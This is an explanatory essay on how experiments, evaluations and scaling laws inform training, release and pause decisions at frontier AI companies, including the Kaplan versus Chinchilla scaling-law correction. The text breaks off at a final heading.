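# How empirical research culture shapes decisions in frontier AI companies

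## What an empirical research culture is and which decisions it could shape

Frontier AI companies, of which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best known, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. They describe much of their work as experiments in which someone proposes a change to how a model learns, tries it at small scale, and keeps or drops it depending on the result. An *empirical research culture* is an organisation's shared habit of settling questions by stating hypotheses, testing them and acting on the results. *Research rigour* is the care with which people design, analyse and report experiments so that others can rely on the conclusions. A company can have an empirical culture without much rigour. It can also run careful experiments and then decide on other grounds, such as a competitor's upcoming launch or a shortage of chips.

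So the number of experiments a company runs is weak evidence of how it makes decisions. Finding out requires looking at particular decisions, and to do that one needs to know roughly how a company builds a model and where in that process people have to make choices.

### From data to release

A frontier model is a neural network, a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on an enormous set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model does well on examples, so engineers do not write its behaviour by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review written for policymakers, divides model development into six stages, which overlap in practice.

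Staff first collect and clean the data, removing duplicates and some harmful material. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a very large body of text, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, staff train the model further on chosen examples, rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones. During post-training, developers typically alternate between training and testing until the results meet their specification, so they use tests to develop the model as well as to inspect it at the end. They then add software around the model, such as a chat window, web access and filters that block dangerous requests. The company releases the system to the public, to selected customers or only to its own staff, then monitors its behaviour and updates it. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

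Four decisions recur along this path: which recipe to train, whether to release the result, which safeguards to add, and whether to stop.

A recipe is the set of choices about data, network design and training method. No company can train a full-size model ten different ways and keep the best one, so staff try ideas on small models and use scaling laws, fitted formulas that predict how well a bigger model will learn. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* separates the engineering of a model from the research, which it defines as deciding what experiments to run, interpreting the results and choosing what to try next. Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence*, an interview with an Anthropic researcher, describes how useful experiments are passed up to the people who decide the big training runs, who want to reduce uncertainty before they commit the computing power. This is one insider's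 account on an investor's site, but it is plausible. Of the four decisions, the choice of recipe is the easiest to inform with experiments, because the trials cost far less than the real run and produce a number that the decision-makers already care about.

Release decisions are seldom a plain yes or no. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said at the Council on Foreign Relations that the company held back the first version of its model Claude for about six months because staff were unsure how safe it was. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a much stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to a limited group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software. It made wider release of models that capable conditional on new safeguards that could reliably prevent misuse.

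A company can release one model as two products with different safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (a system card is the report a company publishes with a model on its tests and their results) covers two configurations with identical weights. Fable 5.1 is available to everyone and has filters that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of those filters for vetted users. Tests of the model without filters help determine whether it needs safeguards, and other tests show how well the filters resist attack and how often they block innocent requests. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin in cybersecurity and accepted that Fable 5.1 would refuse some harmless work. Measurements can quantify this tradeoff, but someone still has to decide how much inconvenience to users a given reduction in risk justifies.

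A company can decide to stop or wait at any stage. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reported that the company was also moving more than 100 technical employees towards projects that included alignment, the work of making models behave as intended. In a passage of his essay reproduced by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei gave the reason as a higher standard of alignment and security than the company had at the time, and ruled out any incident as the cause. Although the stated reason is a standard rather than a single test result, experiments could still matter in January by showing whether Anthropic has met it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee,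 had complained to Fortune (2026) about earlier slowdowns of this sort, asking for "predictable, verifiable pacing" in place of ad hoc decisions. Some companies have tried to commit themselves in advance by setting capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which they have said they will add safeguards or hold back.

### The experimenter's tools

Suppose a team suspects that more computer code in the pretraining data would make a model better at mathematics. A *hypothesis* is a claim specific enough that a result could count against it, for instance that doubling the share of code will raise the model's score on a maths test. The *baseline* is what the team compares the new version with, here the same model trained on the old data. An *ablation* changes or removes one component of a training recipe to measure its effect. In this case, the team trains the model again without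 the code and keeps everything else the same. An *evaluation* is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves, such as 500 maths problems with known answers. A *benchmark* is a fixed evaluation that people reuse to compare many models.

Suppose the baseline gets 70% of the 500 problems right and the new version gets 72%. The *standard error* measures how much a score would vary by chance if the team repeated the test. For a share *p* of correct answers on *n* independent questions, it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), or about two percentage points here. Because both scores are uncertain, the gap between them has a standard error of nearly three points if the team treats them as separate samples. (Comparing the two models question by question can reduce this error.) A two-point gain with that much uncertainty is a poor reason to rebuild the training data, and halving the standard error would take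 four times as many questions. Anthropic shows the same caution in its system card, describing Mythos 5.1's net accuracy on factual questions as slightly below its predecessor's but "within error bars".

An *A/B test* makes the comparison with real users. A randomly chosen half of a chatbot's users get the new model, and the company compares how many of each half come back the following week. Choosing at random keeps the keener users from clustering in one group. Such tests need far more people than one might expect. *Trustworthy A/B Patterns and the Winner's Curse* (2026) describes eight tests of common website changes, such as rounded buttons and faster pages, with a median of 2.4 million users. The researchers sized the tests to have an 80% chance of detecting effects of 0.3% to 2.2%, depending on the test. Even so, they could not get clear answers within a practical time about revenue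 per user or the share of visitors who bought something.

*Preregistration* means writing down the hypothesis, the measure and the analysis before seeing any data. The team with the code-heavy data might record in advance that it will adopt the new mixture only if the maths score rises by at least five points. Without that record, a team that runs twenty evaluations can usually find one on which the mixture it prefers looks better. Capability thresholds use part of this idea. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes safety frameworks in which developers specify beforehand the capabilities that would pose intolerable risk without sufficient safeguards. A full preregistration would also specify exactly how developers will interpret the scores.

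### Three kinds of rigour

AI researchers state a hypothesis before testing it less often than talk of an experimental culture suggests. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen, 2026) contrasts confirmatory research, which checks a prediction, with exploratory research, which starts from a working baseline and tries variations to see what happens. Nguyen, who works at Google DeepMind, finds that exploratory research prevails in the field. Exploring is fine, but an improvement found by trying many things deserves a fresh test before anyone commits a training run to it.

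Nguyen distinguishes three kinds of rigour in AI. Conceptual rigour is clarity about terms and assumptions, such as what "intelligence" or "understanding" means. Epistemic rigour covers the standards for producing knowledge: whether others can reproduce a finding, whether it allows predictions, and whether anyone can explain it. Operational rigour is the ability to build and run systems that meet a defined standard of performance, through testing, monitoring and sound engineering. It rests on well-understood theory in aeronautics, but in AI, by Nguyen's account, it "substitutes for" understanding that the field does not yet have. Benchmarks make this substitution possible because developers can use the same score to judge a method and to improve it.

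A company can easily be strong in one kind of rigour and weak in another. If it tests thousands of changes and keeps every one that raises its scores, its operational rigour will improve its models, but its epistemic rigour may still be poor. Comparisons between training methods depend heavily on settings that staff choose before training begins, such as how large a step the model takes at each correction. A new method may win only because its inventors spent longer tuning it than tuning the baseline, and nobody would notice until the advantage vanished at full scale. Symbolic AI, the older approach based on explicit rules, had the opposite imbalance. Researchers could trace every step its systems took, but the systems broke down outside carefully constrained conditions.

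Conceptual weakness is harder to spot, because the experiments can look excellent. Anthropic tested how well a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards could run influence campaigns, and the model scored within the range the company associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test appeared to be saturated, with models now scoring too high for it to tell them apart, and because it measured success against simulated people. Both reasons are fair, and the company deserves credit for publishing an awkward score. But they also mean that a carefully run evaluation could not establish whether the model could manipulate real people, which was its purpose.

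Nguyen argues that the relative importance of the three kinds of rigour depends on the goal. Progress towards more general capability favours operational rigour, since developers can optimise against a score without knowing why a method works. Alignment depends more on the other two, because it requires saying what a model must never do and predicting its behaviour in untested conditions. If that is right, a company's success at training better models is weak evidence that it can judge when a model is safe to release. Nguyen's paper is a philosophical analysis and includes no measurements of companies. *Rigor in AI* (Olteanu, Blodgett and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes six parts, including rigour in what researchers report and in the inferences they draw. It uses "epistemic" differently, to refer to the background knowledge that informs what to work on.

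### The alchemy dispute

*Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018) traces complaints about standards in AI back to 1976, when Drew McDermott accused AI researchers of abandoning self-discipline. The modern debate began at the NIPS machine learning conference in 2017, when Google researcher Ali Rahimi, accepting a test-of-time award with Ben Recht, said that machine learning had become alchemy. *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) explains that the charge was about tricks that work well in practice but that people understand very poorly, and compares the situation to cryptography before Claude Shannon and others developed a theory of it.

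Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, called the charge insulting and wrong in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*. He replied that inventions have almost always come before the theory that explains them, as the telescope came before optics and the steam engine before thermodynamics. He also thought the attitude was dangerous, since it had once led researchers to abandon neural networks for more than ten years because the methods had no mathematical guarantees, although they worked. He compared staying with methods one can analyse while others work better to looking for lost car keys under the street light after dropping them somewhere else.

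The reply is a good defence of working without a theory, but a weaker defence of careless experiments. James Watt had no theory of thermodynamics, but he could still measure how much coal a new engine burned compared with an old one. In April 2018 Rahimi and several collaborators, with D. Sculley as first author, shifted the argument to experimental standards in a short paper on empirical rigour. They worried that these standards had not kept up with the pace of results, and that in some cases this had slowed progress. Hutson reported in *Has Artificial Intelligence Become Alchemy?* that they documented examples of the problem and offered remedies. This kind of rigour requires fair baselines and honest comparisons, which a company can have long before anyone explains why deep learning works.

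### Three questions to ask of a claimed influence

If a company says an experiment led it to train, release, restrict or delay a model, the result should have come before the decision. A team that has already committed its chips or announced a launch date can go on testing, but it is then testing a choice it has already made. The dates of the result and the decision would show which came first, but outsiders often don't have them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that policymakers and the public know little about how companies develop, evaluate and safeguard most of the advanced models, and least about those that companies use only internally.

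One way to tell whether an experiment shaped a decision is to ask whether a different result would have changed it. Safety concerns delayed the release of the first Claude by about six months, but to call that a decision by experiment, we would need to know which findings would have shortened or lengthened the delay. The doubt is stronger for the influence-campaign test, where a high score was treated as inconclusive. If a low score would have counted as reassurance, then on this test alone either result would have favored release.

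A test may not measure what a decision depends on. Even with millions of users, the website experiments gave no clear answer about revenue, and a firm in that position will be tempted to measure clicks and base decisions about revenue on them. AI companies face the same temptation whenever they use an exam-style benchmark as a substitute for evidence from months of real use. An evaluation that tests a model with simulated people can be large, repeatable and precise, and still not show how real people would respond.

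## What companies and their staff say about how they decide

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all say, in much the same words, that they learn by experiment. These statements alone show only that the companies like the idea. Explanations of particular choices are more useful, because a reader can ask whether the stated reason could have come from an experiment.

### Anthropic's case for studying large models

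The most developed statement is Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023). Its premise is that scientists progress quickly only when they work closely with what they study. For AI safety, the company wrote, the primary source of "ground truth" is evidence from training and testing models. It warned that researchers who rely on theory alone could easily focus on problems that never arise and miss large ones that do. Anthropic therefore treats its research plans as short-term bets and expects to change them as it learns more.

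Anthropic gave four reasons for working on large models, even though small ones are cheaper to experiment on. Many of the most serious dangers may appear only in systems near human level, so researchers can't study them properly in weaker ones. Some safety methods work only on large models. One is Constitutional AI, which trains a model to follow a written set of principles. Researchers also need to see how a method's effects change as models grow, since they want to use it on future models. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, Anthropic expects that only work with them will produce compelling evidence of it.

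The third reason is ordinary good engineering and hard to dispute. The first is more awkward, because someone has to build a dangerous system before anyone can study it. Anthropic acknowledged that safety research could speed up the deployment of dangerous technology, but said that too much caution would leave the most careful researchers studying systems far behind the frontier. The argument is also convenient for a company that wants to build frontier models. It shows that safety researchers need access to such models, but not that they need to work for a company that sells them.

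Anthropic also conceded that the worst scenarios might look like the best ones until very powerful systems exist, in which case good results on today's models would provide little reassurance.

In the same essay, Anthropic gives more detail about the first Claude, whose delay Amodei attributed to doubts about safety. The company says it trained the model in spring 2022, chose to use it for safety research, and began deploying Claude once the gap between it and the best public models had narrowed. The two accounts are compatible, since a model adds less danger when the public already has something similar. But the change Anthropic describes was in the rest of the market, and its account mentions no finding about Claude that made release acceptable.

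Anthropic's current description of itself, *Making AI systems you can rely on*, includes the heading "Safety Is a Science". Under it, the company says it does research, applies it to products and feeds what it learns back into research. One of its seven stated values is an empirical approach to problems, which means finding the simplest solution and iterating from there. Another is that the company's mission is "the final arbiter in our decisions". The description is partly recruitment material, so it is weak evidence of how the company acts, but even it places the mission above experimental results.

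### What the leaders of OpenAI and Google DeepMind say

In *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, calls the study of deep learning "largely an experimental science". Staff try to make testable predictions, but the large training runs are experiments too, and the results sometimes surprise them. Results become harder to interpret as models become more capable. Current methods also tend to improve easily measured skills faster than others.

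Pachocki gives two examples of how OpenAI set its direction. Around 2017, after several projects had shown that more computing power consistently improved results, the company sought far more of it than it had planned and concentrated on a few research directions that could use it. This is one of the better examples in the companies' statements of research shaping a decision, because the results came first and bore directly on it, although Pachocki was writing nine years later about a decision that had turned out well. The other example, about mathematics, involves a judgement that experiments could not settle. OpenAI believes it could make its models better at mathematical research by focusing on it, but gives priority to automating AI research and alignment work because it considers them more urgent.

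OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* says "We treat safety as a science", which is almost the same phrase Anthropic uses. The company says it runs evaluations throughout training and deployment to "inform" its training, launch and mitigation plans, but "inform" could mean almost any amount of influence. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, argued that the post subtly tilted the company towards releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. This is a dispute about the burden of proof, which matters most when a test is inconclusive. Two companies could get the same ambiguous score on the same evaluation and make opposite decisions because one requires evidence of safety and the other requires evidence of danger.

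Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, goes furthest in presenting a company as a scientific institution. In Hassabis and Manyika (2026), *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science*, he describes himself as a scientist first, who works best by forming hypotheses and designing experiments to test them. He says it is an "open empirical question" whether larger models alone will lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human mind. Google DeepMind therefore pursues both greater scale and new ideas. That is reasonable while the question is open, but it doesn't show what result would make the company drop either one. The interviewer, James Manyika, a senior executive at Google's parent company, did not press him on this. Tech Health Science's *Demis Hassabis warns about AI* (2025) reports that Hassabis also said, at a summit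 in San Francisco in late 2025, that rigour gives his company an advantage.

In *Demis Hassabis*, an interview for the Nobel Prize website, Hassabis defended private funding for research as long as researchers stay true to the scientific method, which he felt Google DeepMind did. But the essay *Do Not Disturb My Circles* quotes a 2026 interview in which he said he would have preferred to build the later stages of AGI slowly, in a "CERN-like way", even if it took a decade or two longer. DeepMind had systems roughly equivalent to ChatGPT and had chosen not to release them. Then OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Google joined the race. In April 2026, The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis says Google DeepMind had to return to its startup roots* reported that he described a faster, more "entrepreneurial" way of working.

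A chief executive rarely says that competition overrode the method he preferred, and this statement deserves more weight than his general praise of science. It is only partly an admission against interest, since it also presents him as the cautious one.

### How results reach the people who fix the recipe

Staff accounts are more informative about day-to-day decisions. Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who spent just over a year at OpenAI and helped launch its coding agent Codex, published *Reflections on OpenAI* (2025) three weeks after leaving. When he joined, he asked about the plan for the next quarter, and colleagues told him there wasn't one, though there was later. As at Anthropic, promising small experiments fed into bigger training runs, and the best research managers could combine many separate efforts into one such run.

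French-Owen says that researchers tended to use this freedom to choose problems that intrigued them, and that a problem considered boring or solved probably wouldn't get worked on. A company could therefore miss a good idea because nobody wanted to test it, even if it tested other ideas fairly.

Product decisions seem to have worked differently. In November 2024 OpenAI set a goal of launching a coding agent in 2025. The company had three or four prototypes before it pushed for a launch, and a merged team then built the product in seven weeks. The goal came first, and French-Owen also mentions pressure to launch, though the prototypes and the models' growing skill at coding probably influenced what the team built and when. He says the company tracked plenty of usage data but gave equal attention to "vibes", including what people posted on Twitter.

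Nathan Lambert, who worked on training open models at the research institute Ai2, drew on off-the-record conversations with leaders at frontier companies for Interconnects' *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)*. He writes that a small group must make the final decisions about a model's data and design, because every team's work has to end up in that one model. A company can add teams to collect data or write evaluations fairly easily, but Lambert thinks the group making the final decisions cannot grow. Pretraining happens in a few big runs a year, so an improvement that isn't ready has to wait for the next run. Post-training can take in improvements more or less continuously.

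While developing a post-training recipe called Tülu 3, Lambert's own team evaluated about 1,000 checkpoints, which are saved versions of a model, between mid-July and late November 2024. Some were intermediate versions or competitors' models, but hundreds came from experimental training runs. About 80% of the experiments used the smallest of three model sizes. The team had around ten target evaluations, whereas a frontier company may have hundreds, and Lambert says that good practice for managing so many is far from established. When a change improves results on sixty tests and worsens them on forty, staff still have to debate which tests matter before deciding whether to keep it.

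In Lambert's account, leaders can legitimately move staff and chips towards an area they care about, but trouble starts when they also dictate the answer, by ordering a technical choice that experiments do not support or by holding up a release until it includes results from their own teams. The recipe then begins to reflect who has power in the organisation. Other managers have a reason to force their own contributions in, and the final model gets worse. The damage can be hard to see, because many techniques work to some degree and an imposed choice will sometimes succeed. Lambert objects that even a successful one sets a bad precedent. He does see a place for "yolo runs", though, which are large runs that gamble on changes nobody has fully tested. He calls managing them a coveted skill, as long as the people in charge stay close to the models.

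The mechanism is convincing, but Lambert's evidence about particular companies is weaker. He concludes that Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Google appear to have a healthy bottom-up culture, and that Meta was still looking for one. He bases this partly on how quickly the first four release good models and on the long gaps between Meta's releases. Using culture to explain the good models would be circular if the models are also the evidence for the culture.

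### The argument over researchers at xAI

Elon Musk rejected the job title "researcher" at xAI, his AI company. When an employee advertised for researchers and engineers on 29 July 2025, Musk replied that xAI was deleting the distinction that day and that "there are only engineers". In the posts that NDTV reproduced, he said that the two titles disguised a two-tier system and that "researcher" was a relic of academia and a "low-accountability" term. He added that his rocket company, SpaceX, did more advanced research on rockets and satellites than all university laboratories combined, and that it called the people who did this work engineers.

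This is partly right, since an engineer who test-fires a rocket is running an experiment, whatever their job title. Lambert also warns against separating engineers too far from model training and says unglamorous work on data is often the most useful.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, objected mainly to judging researchers and engineers by the same criteria. According to The Hans India's *Meta’s AI Chief Yann LeCun Warns Musk’s Plan to Merge Research*, he argued that breakthroughs need long horizons and little interference from product managers, as at Bell Labs and Xerox PARC. He also said that a company that evaluates researchers like engineers risks killing breakthroughs. Lambert partly agrees, since he would keep long-term research apart from the team building the next model. But OpenAI and Anthropic also give their technical staff a single title, "Member of Technical Staff".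 Musk's posts don't show whether xAI changed how it funded and judged long-term work, which is the important question.

In March 2026 Musk wrote that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it from the foundations. His statement came after the July 2025 order to drop researchers' titles, but that sequence does not show that the order caused the trouble. *Elon Musk admits xAI ‘wasn’t built right’ as only 2 co-founders remain* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that nine of Musk's eleven co-founders had left since 2024, a period that began well before the order. SpaceX had bought xAI a month before Musk's statement. Macrohard, a project to build an agent that could do any office worker's job, had reportedly stalled after its leader left within weeks of taking over. Musk also apologised for having turned away talented applicants. Any of these could have hurt xAI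 even if it had kept its researchers' titles, and there is no way to observe how it would have done with them.

In June 2026, LeCun called xAI a failure and said that Musk would struggle to hire top people because of how he had treated the previous team, according to Gizmodo. Even LeCun did not base this later criticism on job titles. The order may still have done harm, for example by putting off people who wanted to do long-term research. Showing this would require evidence such as candidates who declined offers for this reason or exploratory projects that xAI cancelled after July 2025.

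### What practitioners say about evaluations

For *More than Marketing?* (2024), Hardy, Reuel and colleagues interviewed 19 people in the United States in September 2024 about how they use test results at work. Eight worked in research, eight in product and three in policy. All of them used benchmarks to compare models. In product and policy work, though, people often found the scores insufficient for a substantive decision, and a low score was more likely to rule a model out than a high score was to get it approved. One research engineer called a very poor result a "hammer blow" that could end a project. A software developer had never seen anyone launch a product, or decide not to, because of a benchmark.

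Those two accounts are not fully consistent, which is unsurprising from 19 people in different jobs. Still, it makes sense to treat drops and rises in scores differently. A sharp drop on a test that a team has used for months probably means something has broken, even if the test is a poor measure of real use. A rise is more ambiguous, because the model may only have got better at that kind of question. A company that uses evaluations this way may block a release because of experimental results, but it looks elsewhere for reasons to approve one. Several interviewees wanted people to try the model as well.

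Smaller companies often have much less evidence to guide their decisions. In *AlphaEval*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) surveyed AI product companies affiliated with a start-up accelerator between December 2025 and January 2026, and 27 of the 50 they invited replied. Seventeen companies (63%) reported low confidence that a new version was better after each model update or change of instructions, two reported none and seven reported high confidence. Only three had structured test sets with automated evaluation, and 19 relied on developers to test as a side task. The 63% has a standard error of about nine percentage points, which doesn't account for any bias from the 23 companies that didn't reply.

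*In-IDE Toolkit for Developers of AI-Based Features* (Sokolov, Gasparian and colleagues, 2026) describes similar habits among application developers. In a survey by the software company JetBrains, 58% said they tested AI features by hand, 42% used user feedback or data from the live product, and 23% built automated evaluation pipelines (respondents could choose more than one answer). The researchers also interviewed eight engineers and found that those without a machine-learning background often shipped a prototype after checking it themselves, then waited to see how users responded. The numbers are plausible, but JetBrains had an interest in finding this problem because it was developing a tool to fix it.

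None of these studies includes an identifiable sample from a frontier company. Lu and colleagues surveyed start-ups, and the JetBrains work concerns people who add AI features to applications. Hardy and colleagues list their interviewees' roles but not their employers, so readers can't tell whether any work at frontier companies. Anthropic has surveyed 16 of its own staff, but about what a model could do, not how the company makes decisions. Frontier companies have far more evaluation staff than a start-up, so we can't assume that 63% of their teams also lack confidence in their updates.

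### Who speaks, and what they can say

Hardy and colleagues recruited people through professional networks, social media and recommendations from earlier interviewees, which tends to reach people who know each other and have opinions about benchmarks. Sixteen of the 19 interviewees were men, and the researchers warn that this imbalance limits how far their conclusions apply.

Inside frontier companies, confidentiality is the larger obstacle. French-Owen promised not to reveal trade secrets and called his view of OpenAI a "little window". While he worked there, he couldn't tell outsiders in detail what he was doing, and the company divided its internal chat into workspaces with different permissions, so even employees saw only part of the company's work. Lambert's sources spoke off the record. People bound by confidentiality agreements are unlikely to volunteer the most useful testimony, which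 would describe an experiment that contradicted a senior leader and what happened next.

Hindsight also makes these accounts neater than the decisions were. OpenAI now says it initially refused to release GPT-2, a 2019 language model, because of an outdated belief that AGI would arrive in a sudden leap. Brundage, in the same post, accused the company of rewriting its history. The problem is worse when a decision succeeds. People can easily remember a successful bet on computing power as a conclusion from evidence, and companies whose similar bets failed have fewer occasions to explain them.

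The people who speak publicly are also a selected group. Executives have products to sell and staff to recruit, while former employees may have grievances or friends they want to protect. French-Owen left OpenAI on good terms and said he might return. David Robinson, who led the writing of its safety reports, resigned in 2026 and called its culture "broken". Both could be describing accurately what they saw, since they held different jobs at different times and French-Owen warned that there was no single OpenAI experience.

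## Small experiments that guide large training runs

The choice of training recipe is the easiest decision at frontier companies to study from outside. Some research groups publish the experiments behind their own models, including their mistakes. Others have trained hundreds of models to measure how often a small trial identifies the right recipe for a large run. Small trials do this quite well when the options clearly differ and the large run isn't too much larger. But they may miss the improvements that matter most at the frontier, and in 2020 a very precise set of small trials led to bad advice that much of the field followed for two years.

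### From a small model to a full run

Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes in unusual detail how the company, which hosts and trains open AI models, used small experiments to guide the training of SmolLM3. The model has 3 billion parameters (weights) and was trained on 11 trillion tokens (words and word fragments).

A team starts from a design that already works. Qwen's developers began with the design of Meta's Llama, and Kimi K2's developers began with that of DeepSeek-V3. The team then tests proposed changes with ablations that use little compute. It can train the full-size model on less text, as Hugging Face did when it trained SmolLM3 on 100 billion tokens for a test, or it can train a smaller model. Hugging Face's main test model had 1 billion parameters and was trained on 45 billion tokens, which took about a day and a half on eight chips.

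Next, the team compares the results. Pretraining loss is often enough to judge a change in network design, but it can mislead when the data changes. Wikipedia text is easier to predict than web pages, so a model trained on it reaches a lower loss without necessarily being more capable. Hugging Face therefore also scored its test models on benchmarks. If a change raises the scores, or saves memory or time without lowering them too much, the team adopts it and tests the next change against the new baseline.

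Before committing chips to the large run, the team has to extrapolate from its small experiments. It can simply assume that the option that performs best at small scale will also perform best at full scale, or it can train models of several sizes, fit a curve to the results and use it to predict performance at full size. In Hugging Face's experience, a team can confidently reject a change that hurts a small model, but a change that helps needs a longer test on a model closer to the final one.

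Small experiments are worth running because intuition is unreliable. Hugging Face warns, for example, that training on scientific papers, which seem like ideal text, doesn't produce stronger models and can make small ones worse, perhaps because the papers' style is so narrow.

### The formula for extrapolating

The best-known curve comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) calls it arguably the most popular form for a scaling law:

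loss = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵃ + *B*/*D*ᵇ

The loss is the pretraining loss at the end of the run, *N* is the number of parameters, and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited text, since nobody can perfectly predict what a writer will put next. The second term is the loss added because the model is finite, and the third is the loss added because its training text is finite. *A* and *B* set the size of these terms, and the exponents *a* and *b* set how quickly they shrink as *N* and *D* grow. Researchers estimate all five constants by training many models and finding the values that best fit their losses.

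Training takes about 6 × *N* × *D* arithmetic operations, so a team that doubles the size of its model on a fixed computing budget must halve the amount of text. The loss is lowest when *a* × *A*/*N*ᵃ equals *b* × *B*/*D*ᵇ, because shifting a little of the budget between model size and text then no longer reduces it. The best model size therefore grows as the budget raised to the power *b*/(*a* + *b*). If *a* and *b* are equal, this power is 0.5, and a company with a hundred times the computing power should make its model ten times larger and train it on ten times as much text.

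### The Kaplan and Chinchilla laws

Two influential studies disagreed about how quickly model size should grow with compute. In January 2020, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues estimated in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that the best model size grows as compute raised to the power 0.73. Most of them worked at OpenAI, where Dario Amodei guided the project. They had trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that the loss fell along smooth curves. Their result implied that a company with ten times the compute should make its model about 5.4 times larger but use only about 1.9 times as much text.

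Developers then built very large models but hardly increased the amount of training text. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, but both were trained on 300 billion tokens. Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion parameters and was trained on slightly less text.

Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with up to 16 billion parameters, and used three methods to estimate how the best model size grows with compute. All three gave a power near 0.5, which means that with ten times the compute, the model and its training text should each be about 3.2 times larger. They calculated that the best model for the compute used on Gopher would be about four times smaller than Gopher and trained on over four times as much text. They then trained such a model, Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens of text. It beat Gopher, GPT-3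 and Megatron-Turing NLG on a wide range of tests, and scored 67.5% on the exam-style benchmark MMLU, over seven points more than Gopher.

Putting the two models into the formula shows why. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) gives the original constants as *E* = 1.693, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, *a* = 0.3392 and *b* = 0.2849. For Gopher, finite size adds about 0.05 to the predicted loss and finite text adds about 0.22. For Chinchilla, they add about 0.09 and 0.14. The extra text lowers Chinchilla's predicted loss by more than its smaller size raises it, so the total is 1.92, compared with 1.97 for Gopher.

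### Why the first law was wrong

*Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) used more than 900 training runs to reproduce Kaplan's result and then correct the method step by step. It started from a version of Kaplan's analysis that gave a power of 0.88, whereas Kaplan and colleagues had reached 0.73 by adjusting for batch size, the amount of text a model reads between updates to its weights.

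| Method, with each correction added in turn | Power | Growth in model size for ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's method, reproduced | 0.84 | 6.8 times |
| Count the cost of the network's last layer | 0.71 | 5.1 times |
| Shorten the warm-up for small models | 0.60 | 4.0 times |
| Lower the learning rate over each run | 0.57 | 3.7 times |
| Tune the settings for each model size (constant learning rate) | 0.50 | 3.1 times |

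Kaplan and colleagues had left out the compute used by the last layer, which converts the network's output into predictions. This omission hardly matters in a large model, but Porian and colleagues found that it excluded up to about 90% of the compute used by their smallest ones. Kaplan and colleagues had also given every model the same warm-up, the period at the start of training when the learning rate (the size of each correction) gradually rises. It was so long that the smaller models needed extra text to get through it. Other settings also suited large models better than small ones. These choices made small models look either worse or less compute-intensive than they were, which changed the slope of the curve.

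Pearce and Song attribute most of the discrepancy to how parameters were counted. Kaplan and colleagues had excluded embedding parameters, which convert tokens into numbers and make up a large share of a small model. When Pearce and Song applied that way of counting to the Chinchilla formula at Kaplan's model sizes, they got powers of 0.74 to 0.78. Porian and colleagues offer an overlapping explanation but give more weight to training settings. Hoffmann and colleagues had found a better law than Kaplan's, but both groups reject the main reason Hoffmann gave for the failure of the old one, which was that Kaplan had not matched the fall in the learning rate to the length of each run.

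The old law also fitted its own data almost perfectly. In the reproduction by Porian and colleagues, the curve with the misleading power of 0.84 had an R² of 0.999 (where 1 is a perfect fit). A good fit shows that the points lie on a curve, but it can't reveal a mistake that distorts all of them in the same way. Hoffmann and colleagues' analysis had flaws too. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) found errors in the third of their three estimates, and margins of error so narrow that they would have required over 600,000 experiments. The corrected fit gives a power of 0.51, which is closer to the other two estimates than the original 0.46.

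Pearce and Song write that the mistake led to "vast amounts of compute" being used inefficiently. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, estimate that by 2023 a developer who followed Kaplan's law would have needed 3.7 times as much compute as one who followed Chinchilla's. They caution that for many models, outsiders don't know which rule the developer used. The oversized models also cost more to run after training.

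Still, the episode is good evidence that experiments influence this decision. According to Porian and colleagues, Kaplan's law influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models. After Chinchilla, developers moved towards smaller models and more text. The results came before the models, and different results would probably have led to different models.

Scaling laws still don't determine what a company should optimize for. The Chinchilla rule of about 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a given training budget. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers now train many models far past this point because a smaller model is cheaper to run afterwards. SmolLM3 was trained on roughly 3,700 tokens per parameter. Hugging Face chose the model's size to fit on a phone, not by using a scaling law.

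### How often small trials pick the winner

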